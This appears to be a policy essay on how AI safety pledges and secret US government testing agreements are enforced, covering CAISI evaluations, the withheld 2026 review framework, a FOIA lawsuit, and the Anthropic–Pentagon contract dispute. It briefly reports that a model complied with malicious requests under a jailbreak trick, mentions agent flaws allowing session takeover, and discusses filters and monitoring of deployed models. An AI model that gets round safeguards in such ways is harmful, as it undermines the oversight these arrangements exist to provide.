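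The Securities and Exchange Commission has brought cases over false claims about AI. In 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. In 2025 the agency sued the founder of the shopping app Nate for allegedly telling investors that AI completed purchases when people did most of the work. These cases show that regulators will act on false claims about technology, but none of them involved a safety pledge.

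A government can write a pledge into its procurement contracts, as the Trump administration has done for political neutrality. Under a July 2025 executive order, agencies may buy only language models that meet the order's principles on accuracy and ideological bias, and a vendor that loses a contract for breaking them may have to pay for removing its model. The same method would work for an audit requirement.

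A false statement is riskier in a contract than in a press release. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses from a contractor that lied to get paid, and it lets employees sue on the government's behalf and keep a share. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its cybersecurity. The act would suit AI well, because employees can see whether an audit is genuine and outsiders usually can't. But the Joint Commitment is not a contract condition, so for now nobody can use the act to enforce it.

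**Reputation.** Bad publicity is the only one of these pressures that needs no legal claim, and critics of AI companies use it constantly, but its effect is uneven. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Worry about the whole industry gives a single company little reason to behave better than its rivals. For that, the public would have to know which company broke which promise and care enough to switch to a competitor.

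OpenAI's experience suggests companies often don't. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that. By then the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded it. The story was widely read among people who follow AI safety, but ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled between November 2023 and August 2024.

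## Who can check an agreement whose terms are secret?

Customers can punish a company for breaking a promise only if they know what it promised. AI companies' safety pledges are public, but the agreements under which the US government tests new models are not, so outsiders can't tell whether developers and officials have kept to them, or what would happen if a test went badly.

### More than 40 evaluations and about seven reports

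In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, signed separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute would get major new models before and after release and suggest safety improvements to the companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

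Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on May 5, 2026. The older partnerships continued under "updated MOUs", a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government has not published the old or the new versions, so outsiders cannot see what changed.

The May announcement describes some of the work. According to NIST, developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models are capable of. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. The announcement doesn't mention how long testers get, which results would count as dangerous, or whether a developer has to wait for the results before releasing the model.

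CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. It has published far fewer reports, about seven. In late 2024, it and its British counterpart released joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its later reports cover Chinese models: several from DeepSeek in NIST's 2025 evaluation, then Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The comparison is rough because one report can cover several models and CAISI doesn't explain what it counts as an evaluation.

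These reports can be very useful to a business choosing a model. The 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. But the reports include American models mainly for comparison with Chinese ones, and a customer who wants to know what CAISI found in the newest American models usually has to rely on the companies for that information.

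Companies sometimes disclose what government tests of their systems found. In September 2025, NIST (2025) pointed readers to posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described the resulting security fixes. OpenAI's post described flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and the company had fixed them within one business day. A company has much less reason to publish a warning it chose to ignore than a flaw it quickly fixed.

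### The events of June to August 2026

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), issued on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, calls for a classified process to measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". But the order does not classify the voluntary framework for giving officials and trusted partners early access to those models. It also states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. Nobody can go to court to enforce the order against the government, under a standard closing clause.

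A week later, officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on June 26 in *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let the center publish as much of its research as possible, and argued that other researchers build on it and American companies use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models. The pause was evidently partial or temporary, since the joint British and American results on Kimi K3 seem to date from late July.

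On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic had to shut the models down worldwide because it can't check its users' nationality at that scale. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the framework. Mythos 5 came back first, for a group of trusted partners whose names the government did not disclose. The department lifted all controls on both models on June 30.

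In the meantime OpenAI had finished GPT-5.6. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government which partners were taking part. Altman called this "bad news" for customers. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not think such a process should become the long-term default, but judged that cooperating was the best way to a wider release. The wider release came on July 9, a day after Axios reported that the administration had approved it.

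The White House announced in early August that the voluntary framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then went over it on August 4 with a group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Everyone else had to rely on leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework covers only closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that could threaten national security, a standard it apparently does not define clearly. Officials would keep a model under tight security during the review and log everyone who used it.

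The order doesn't require the government to publish the framework, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), but many people had expected to see the text. The government hadn't released it by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and was still withholding it at the end of October.

### Is this licensing?

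Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, thinks the word "voluntary" no longer describes the system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that a series of steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. The administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else may have it. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6, but did so two weeks after watching the government take a competitor's models off the market.

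Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He objects that officials can use this power without publishing rules or giving reasons. In his hypothetical example, officials make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

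People on the right have reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime the same day OpenAI limited its release.

The administration says companies remain free to decline. It presents the framework as a balance between American leadership in AI and the danger of cyberattacks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's briefing. A legal argument also supports the administration's account, since an order that claims no statutory power can't require a license. Just Security expects courts would quickly block any attempt to impose one that way. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a position in between, that the order rules out licensing but builds the measuring tools a licensing system would need.

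A direct test would be a developer that refused a request and released its model anyway. No such case is publicly known, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic's shutdown doesn't quite count, because it was a formal order under export control law, not a penalty for staying out of the framework, which did not exist yet. But a company deciding whether to cooperate will care more about what officials can do to it than about which law they would use. On that point Conner seems right, at least for the summer of 2026. Readers would need to see the final framework to judge whether it makes refusal any safer.

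### Good reasons for secrecy

Some of what the government learns is dangerous to publish. A test of whether a model can break into a bank's network has to contain realistic attacks, so a full set of questions with worked answers would be partly a manual for attackers. Publishing it would also spoil the test, since developers could train their models on the questions, on purpose or by accident. Even the scores alone could help a thief decide which model to steal.

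Companies have their own reasons for wanting secrecy. A lab that gives officials an unreleased model without its safeguards is trusting them with its most valuable property and its launch plans. If competitors learned those details, the lab would probably stop taking part, which a voluntary system would allow.

The hardest recent case involves cryptography. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The companies had used their models to help find cryptographic weaknesses and had reported them to the government. If a widely used encryption method has a flaw, replacing the method may take years, and anyone who learns the details in the meantime can exploit the flaw.

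On December 5 the two companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few labs.

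The companies were surely right to hold back the details. Goldwasser could still argue publicly about the policy without knowing how any of the attacks worked, but only because the request had become public. Officials had not announced it. The NSA also has mixed interests in such findings, because its job includes both protecting American codes and breaking other countries' codes.

The US government has faced this problem before with flaws in ordinary software, which its agencies can report to the manufacturer or keep for spying. In 2017 the White House published the charter that governs that choice. It names the agencies that take part and the factors they weigh, while the flaws stay secret. Critics can't check individual decisions, but they can argue about whether the factors are right, which nobody can do with the AI framework.

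### What secrecy costs

In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), the economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum studied the related problem of how letting a manufacturer settle injury claims confidentially affects the safety of its product. In their model, a firm sells a product in two periods and learns from the first how safe it is. Secret settlements keep that information from buyers in the second period.

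In a simplified example with invented numbers, a firm sells 1,000 units in each period. Its design is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the first period's injury claims reveal which it is. Buyers would pay $100 for a product they knew to be safe and $50 for one they knew to be dangerous. If the design is dangerous, the firm can fix it for $40,000 before the second period, or sell it unchanged and pay $10,000 to settle the new claims. When settlements are secret, buyers can't tell the two designs apart or see whether the firm has fixed anything, so they pay the average of $75.

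| Second-period profit on a dangerous design | Firm sells it again | Firm fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can learn about the claims | $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000 | $100,000 − $40,000 = $60,000 |
| Settlements are secret | $75,000 − $10,000 = $65,000 | $75,000 − $40,000 = $35,000 |

The firm fixes the product only when claims are public. This matches Daughety and Reinganum's main result, that confidentiality lowers the average safety of what firms sell.

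Secrecy also hurts careful firms. A firm with a safe design earns $75,000 instead of $100,000, because a firm with secret settlements would have the same clean public record. Before it knows how its design will turn out, a firm can expect to make $80,000 in the second period if claims are public but only $70,000 if they are secret. It would therefore pay up to $10,000 for a believable way to commit to openness. Daughety and Reinganum similarly conclude that a firm may choose openness if a credible outside auditor is cheap enough.

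Like the secret settlement, a testing agreement can keep customers from learning about a flaw. If CAISI finds a serious flaw in one AI model and none in another, customers who never hear about it will treat the two developers alike, and the one that spent money on safety gets no reward. But the government knows the result, and the officials who tested the AI model can press its developer to fix the flaw, which nobody does in the economists' model. The economists' model also depends on buyers paying less for a dangerous product. Someone whose hospital is hacked with the help of an AI system was probably never a customer of its developer, so openness would have to work through regulators, insurers and courts as well as prices.

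During the 1990s, for example, Firestone settled lawsuits over tires whose treads had separated, often on confidential terms. It recalled millions of the tires only in 2000, and federal investigators eventually linked them to more than 200 deaths. Nobody can say how many of those people would have lived if the early settlements had been public. But Congress saw the hidden claims as part of the problem, and in 2000 it passed a law requiring carmakers and tire makers to report death and injury claims to the safety regulator.

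*Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court*, a 2004 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, covered 288,846 civil cases in 52 federal districts. It found sealed settlement agreements in 1,270 of them, or about one in 227. In 97 percent of those 1,270 cases, the complaint was still open to the public, so anyone could read what the plaintiff had accused the defendant of.

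The study offers limited reassurance because it counted only agreements filed with a court, which leaves out most confidential settlements. Complaints contain only accusations, so even after settlements like Character.AI's, the public can read what a family alleged but not most of the evidence. Outsiders can learn even less about the government's testing agreements, because no complaint precedes them and people may not know that a particular model was reviewed.

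**Competitors.** Secrecy has also divided the industry. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the officials' preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the framework published. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* notes that a company outside the briefing might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. These reports give some support to Heath's prediction that large companies would use such a scheme to keep out smaller rivals, though nobody has shown that the large companies asked for the secrecy.

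**Customers and legislators.** Hospitals, banks and universities that had built services on Anthropic's models lost access to them for nineteen days in June. They couldn't have planned for it, because no published rule describes when the government may cut off access to a model or how access is restored. Protect Democracy also told the court that California's legislators were voting on AI standards without having seen the federal ones. A group asking a judge for quick disclosure has a reason to stress the urgency, but it is clearly hard to write a state law consistent with federal standards you haven't seen.

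### What freedom-of-information law exempts

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a US agency for its records and sue if the agency refuses. The agency has to justify each refusal under one of nine exemptions and release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The act doesn't cover records held only by a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on August 7 and also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. It sued four agencies on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Later that month the government handed over 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that these revealed the framework "very partly" (2026, *Secret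 US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

The government withheld the important documents. On October 30 it sent Protect Democracy an index of 30 further records, 60 pages in all, but released none of the pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that this was despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. The index is public and unintentionally informative, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what it lists.

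| What the government withheld | Exemptions it claimed |
|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 7 pages, dated July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| A draft executive order on AI security, 7 pages, dated May 24, which the government treats as the record on legal authority | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners, 46 pages, June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The 28 messages support Conner's case. The index describes them as notices to the labs about which partners had been cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest is from the day before OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6. When officials clear a company's customers one by one, the process looks a good deal like licensing, even if the company agreed to it.

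Exemption 1 protects information that is properly classified for national security reasons. The government now argues that releasing the framework could cause grave damage. But in August a White House official explained the decision not to publish by saying that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That suggests the framework was not classified at the time. The remark was informal and may have been imprecise, and the rules allow officials to classify a document after someone has requested it, if they follow a stricter procedure. A judge would still probably want to know what had changed.

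Exemption 3 covers records that another statute protects, here the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law shields warnings about cyber threats that companies share with the government. It applies more naturally to a report of a software flaw than to rules the government wrote itself. Exemption 4 protects confidential business information, and the government says it drew its list of trusted partners from the labs' private customer lists. This is probably its best argument, though it doesn't cover the criteria for choosing among those customers.

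Exemption 5 protects internal advice, including drafts and discussions with lawyers. Courts usually don't let agencies use it to hide a policy they have adopted and are applying to outsiders, because that would amount to secret law. The government has also claimed a separate privilege for communications with the president, which can cover final documents as well as drafts. Withholding the draft order from May is a much more ordinary use of the exemption.

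Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by early November. A judge can read the documents privately and order the agencies to release all or part of them, and would normally publish an opinion explaining why. A ruling may therefore be the best chance of learning the agreement's terms, but the judge would decide only whether the law requires disclosure, not whether the framework is good.

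### Britain's memoranda and METR's redacted assessment

In other arrangements, officials and companies have chosen something between full publication and none. The British government has published its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the first in February 2025. Each is a few pages long, describes the areas in which the two sides want to cooperate, such as public services and security research, and states that it isn't legally binding.

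Because the memoranda are public, a member of Parliament can ask what a partnership has produced, or whether officials who hope to attract a company's investment can test its models strictly. The memoranda don't explain how Britain's AI Security Institute tests a particular model or what happens if the result is bad. Critics could not enforce them, and most of what critics would want to know about testing is not in them. Still, publishing them seems to have done no serious harm, which makes it harder to believe that the American agreements have to be entirely secret.

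*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published by METR on November 5, 2026, gives a definite finding but leaves out much of the evidence for it. METR used internal company data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that on well-specified tasks they were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up too.

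A reader can't check METR's estimate, and it is uncomfortable that the company under assessment decided what to remove. But the reader knows who made the estimate, what they concluded, that important evidence is missing, and why it is missing. METR was also free to disagree with Anthropic in public, and it said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days after the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed, so the timing doesn't prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

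| | Terms of the arrangement | Findings about a named model or company |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's testing agreements | Described in announcements | Published for Chinese models, rarely for American ones |
| The August 2026 framework | Withheld | Withheld |
| Britain's memoranda | Published, but general | Published for some models |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Described in part | Published, without most of the key evidence |

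CAISI could fairly easily follow the example of the redacted assessment. After testing an AI model, it could publish a page saying that it had done so, what kinds of danger it looked for, and whether it had asked for changes. Someone with the right clearance, such as an inspector general or congressional committee staff, could then check that the page fairly represented the full report, a safeguard that METR's readers don't have.

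### What could be public without exposing a hazard

Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, made the most useful attempt to separate what should stay secret from what should be public. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and that some details should stay classified. She would protect particular technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. The table follows her proposals and adds what officials could withhold in each case.

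| Subject | What could be public | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Which models the review covers | The kinds of capability that trigger it, and a rough screen that developers can apply themselves | The test questions and exact scoring |
| Length | When the clock starts, the maximum, and what happens when time runs out | The launch date of a model nobody has announced |
| Early access | The criteria, and how many organizations of each type qualify | Names that would give attackers a target |
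| Outcome | Release, release with conditions, delay or restriction, with a general reason and the legal basis | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Appeals | Who hears them and how often they succeed | The developer's trade secrets |
| The legal basis for the whole system | The statute or other authority officials rely on | Lawyers' confidential advice |

Early access may matter most in practice. De Mooy says roughly 100 organizations have been approved, with no published criteria for approval. A hospital that was turned down, or never knew it could ask, has no way to argue that it should have been included.

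She draws her main precedent from export controls. For decades, American encryption rules have used published figures, such as key length, so that companies could work out whether they needed a license while the government kept its codebreaking methods secret. But a published limit encourages companies to stop just short of it. After the United States set performance limits on AI chips for China in 2022, Nvidia designed a slower chip that fell just under them. This is a problem when the published figure is only a stand-in for danger, as computing power is. It is much less of a problem when the limit describes the danger itself, because a developer that deliberately makes its model too weak to break into a power grid has achieved the rule's purpose.

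Yearly totals could reveal which developer was involved, since so few companies build frontier models. If officials reported that they had reviewed one model in March and delayed it for three weeks, people in the industry would know whose it was. Officials could wait several months to publish such figures, until the developer had released or abandoned the model.

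## What happens when a government and a laboratory disagree about a contract?

Outsiders know far more about Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon than about any testing agreement, because the two had a contract dispute in early 2026 and Anthropic sued. In court, the government had to file private emails and the memo behind its decision.

### From a usage policy to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work, so that the Pentagon could use Claude for analyzing foreign intelligence and even for offensive hacking. But it still barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets without a person making the decision.

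The limits caused no trouble at first. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon added a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft clauses by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March.

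On January 9 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense), made the demand general policy. In a memo, he gave the Pentagon 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Tillipman, he also told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The agency that buys for the civilian government has since proposed a similar clause.

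Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive government computer systems. He might instead get Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

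Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on March 3, relying on two statutes.

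Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, reports their assurance that military contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### What each side wanted

Anthropic's first reason for keeping the limits was technical. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. The company also thought AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its moral reason was that dropping the limits would betray the purpose its founders had created it for. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered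 to help it switch to another vendor.

The Pentagon's main argument was that the law sets the limits on what the military may do, and that the president and the commanders under him should decide what to do within those limits. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use is claiming what Hegseth called "veto power" over operations. A defender of this position could add that if every supplier did this, soldiers would have to check a different list of banned uses for each tool.

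Michael's four-page memo of March 2 added practical worries. Officials can't tell how an AI model will behave by looking inside it, so they have to trust the company that trained it. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war if it thought the military had crossed one of its lines. He also wrote that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit.

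Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Finally, Michael complained that Anthropic had used the negotiations for publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

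The argument about who should decide is strong and does not depend on any claim about technology, but it is a reason to buy from another company, not to treat Anthropic as a saboteur. The technical argument did badly in court. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or change or shut down a model it has delivered. The government then argued that a new version might contain hidden flaws. But it conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company.

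Michael's own conduct also weakens his case. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the decision, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". The threat to use the Defense Production Act damages his case less than Lin thought, because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable, and an army that depends on such a supplier has more reason to worry.

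Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes the best short case for the Pentagon's side. He thinks a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty for commanders when it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool they depend on. (He also filed a brief supporting the government.)

### Two ways to write a limit

The first disclosed terms of OpenAI's rival agreement allowed any lawful use and referred to existing rules on surveillance, intelligence and autonomous weapons. Within days, an amendment added a sentence on domestic surveillance. OpenAI also said Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

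A contract's references to existing rules matter a good deal for weapons. Pentagon policy since 2012 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The policy does not ban autonomous weapons outright, and the Pentagon can rewrite it on its own. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the rules as they stand today, but outsiders cannot check how this works without the full text.

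According to Tillipman, the two designs differ mainly in who interprets the limits. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws and policies that the government interprets.

Anthropic had limited power to enforce its usage policy. Lin found that the policy was purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon did with Claude nor block a banned use. OpenAI's wording was weaker, but its controls may have been stronger. It says it runs its models on its own cloud system, with filters and monitoring it can update, and that staff with security clearances are involved.

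| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's disclosed terms |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Two uses banned outright | Any lawful use, plus a ban on intentional domestic surveillance |
| Who interprets it first | The Pentagon in practice, though the ban doesn't depend on what the law allows | The Pentagon, because the limits refer to laws and policies it applies |
| Can the company see a banned use? | No | OpenAI says it can |
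| Can the company block one? | Not in a model it has already delivered, though it can train a new version to refuse | OpenAI says it can |

OpenAI's filters could conflict with the "any lawful use" clause by blocking a request that Pentagon lawyers consider legal. The disclosed terms don't specify which would prevail, and Hegseth's memo favors the clause. Altman told his staff he hoped good models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them", which sounds more like a bargaining position than a contractual right.

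### A search that turns up Americans

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on OpenAI's new sentence. Soldiers abroad seize the records of a money-transfer business they suspect of funding an armed group. The records list two million payments. An officer asks the AI system for the name of everyone who paid any of 50 suspect accounts, and it returns 600 names, 40 of them with addresses in the United States.

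The officer doesn't work for an intelligence agency, so OpenAI's exclusion of those agencies doesn't apply. The new sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment and two statutes. The government might read this opening as a condition on everything that follows, so that any lawful search is allowed. OpenAI might reply that the opening is only a reminder that the law also applies. Tillipman thinks the structure of the disclosed terms favors the government's reading.

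Under the rest of the sentence, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In surveillance law, a "U.S. person" is mainly a citizen or permanent resident. If one of the 40 is a foreign student in Ohio, the promise probably doesn't cover that student.

The disclosed text doesn't define "domestic surveillance" either. The records came from abroad, but they show how people in the United States spend their money. Even if this counts as surveillance, the officer was looking for the armed group's funders, not for Americans. The government could therefore keep the list of 40 names while calling it an incidental result and saying that nobody used the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance.

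If the officer then asks the system to compile everything in the files about those 40 people, the request looks intentional, but officials could describe it as the next step in the same foreign investigation. Tillipman warns that compliance can come to depend on how the government describes a task rather than on what the system produces.

Anthropic's wording might not have stopped the officer either, because forty people may be too few to count as "mass surveillance" and Anthropic would not have known about the search. But Anthropic's worry that Claude might collect more than the user intended fits this case well.

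A better clause would specify how to handle incidental results. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include those that officials can foresee, or requiring a procedure when incidental results appear. In the example, the system could hide the 40 names until a lawyer approved their release. American intelligence agencies already do something similar when they mask many Americans' names in their reports.

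### What a vendor can do about a breach

If OpenAI believed that the second search broke the agreement, it could withdraw its models, assuming the agreement allows it. By then the officer would already have the information. Withdrawal may also be impossible in practice. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

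OpenAI could also claim breach of contract. Under a standard procurement contract, the Contract Disputes Act requires the company to submit its claim first to the official who manages the contract, and it can then appeal to a specialized board or court. But OpenAI might lose no money from an improper search of other people's payments, so it could win and still recover little.

The act does not cover other transaction agreements, such as Anthropic's $200 million deal. A company that forgot to negotiate a dispute process, or wanted the deal too much to insist on one, may have no clear procedure to follow. OpenAI has not said which kind of agreement it signed.

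Intermediaries make Anthropic's usage policy harder to enforce. Claude reached classified networks through a system run by Palantir, and it was partners like Palantir that agreed to the policy for Pentagon work. If soldiers broke the policy on those networks, Anthropic's most direct claim would probably be against a partner, which would not want to quarrel with the Pentagon on Anthropic's behalf.

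Technical safeguards take effect without a claim or lawsuit, but a filter can misclassify a legitimate request in the middle of an operation. This is a version of Michael's worry, and it applies to OpenAI's filters at least as much as to Anthropic's terms.

The government had much stronger options. It could have ended the agreement or let it run out, but Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon did not wind down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, at least ten times the maximum value of the agreement. It sued in both San Francisco and Washington on March 9, because challenges under one of the two statutes can go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. It did not claim breach of contract in either case.

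### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her main finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The timing helped Anthropic's case. The private negotiations had stayed polite, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Trump and Hegseth then acted the day after Amodei's public refusal, and their posts attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance".

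The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking out. Lin relied on one of the government's own filings, in which its lawyers had written that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if so, signing would not have spared the company the measures, and its refusal to sign could not fully explain them.

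The government has more freedom to respond to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this freedom did not cover these measures, because a customer can stop buying but cannot order other companies to stop. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the more lenient test for the government as an employer or customer.

She also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to answer first, because the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistakes about its technology. The label also did not meet the requirements of the 2010 statute she was applying, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The statute requires the secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, but the record did not show which alternatives the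 Pentagon had considered.

Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favor. She rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Henderson's dissent

The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the exclusion of Claude under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The three judges on the case had already refused to suspend the exclusion in April. They wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the exclusion, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and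 did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war.

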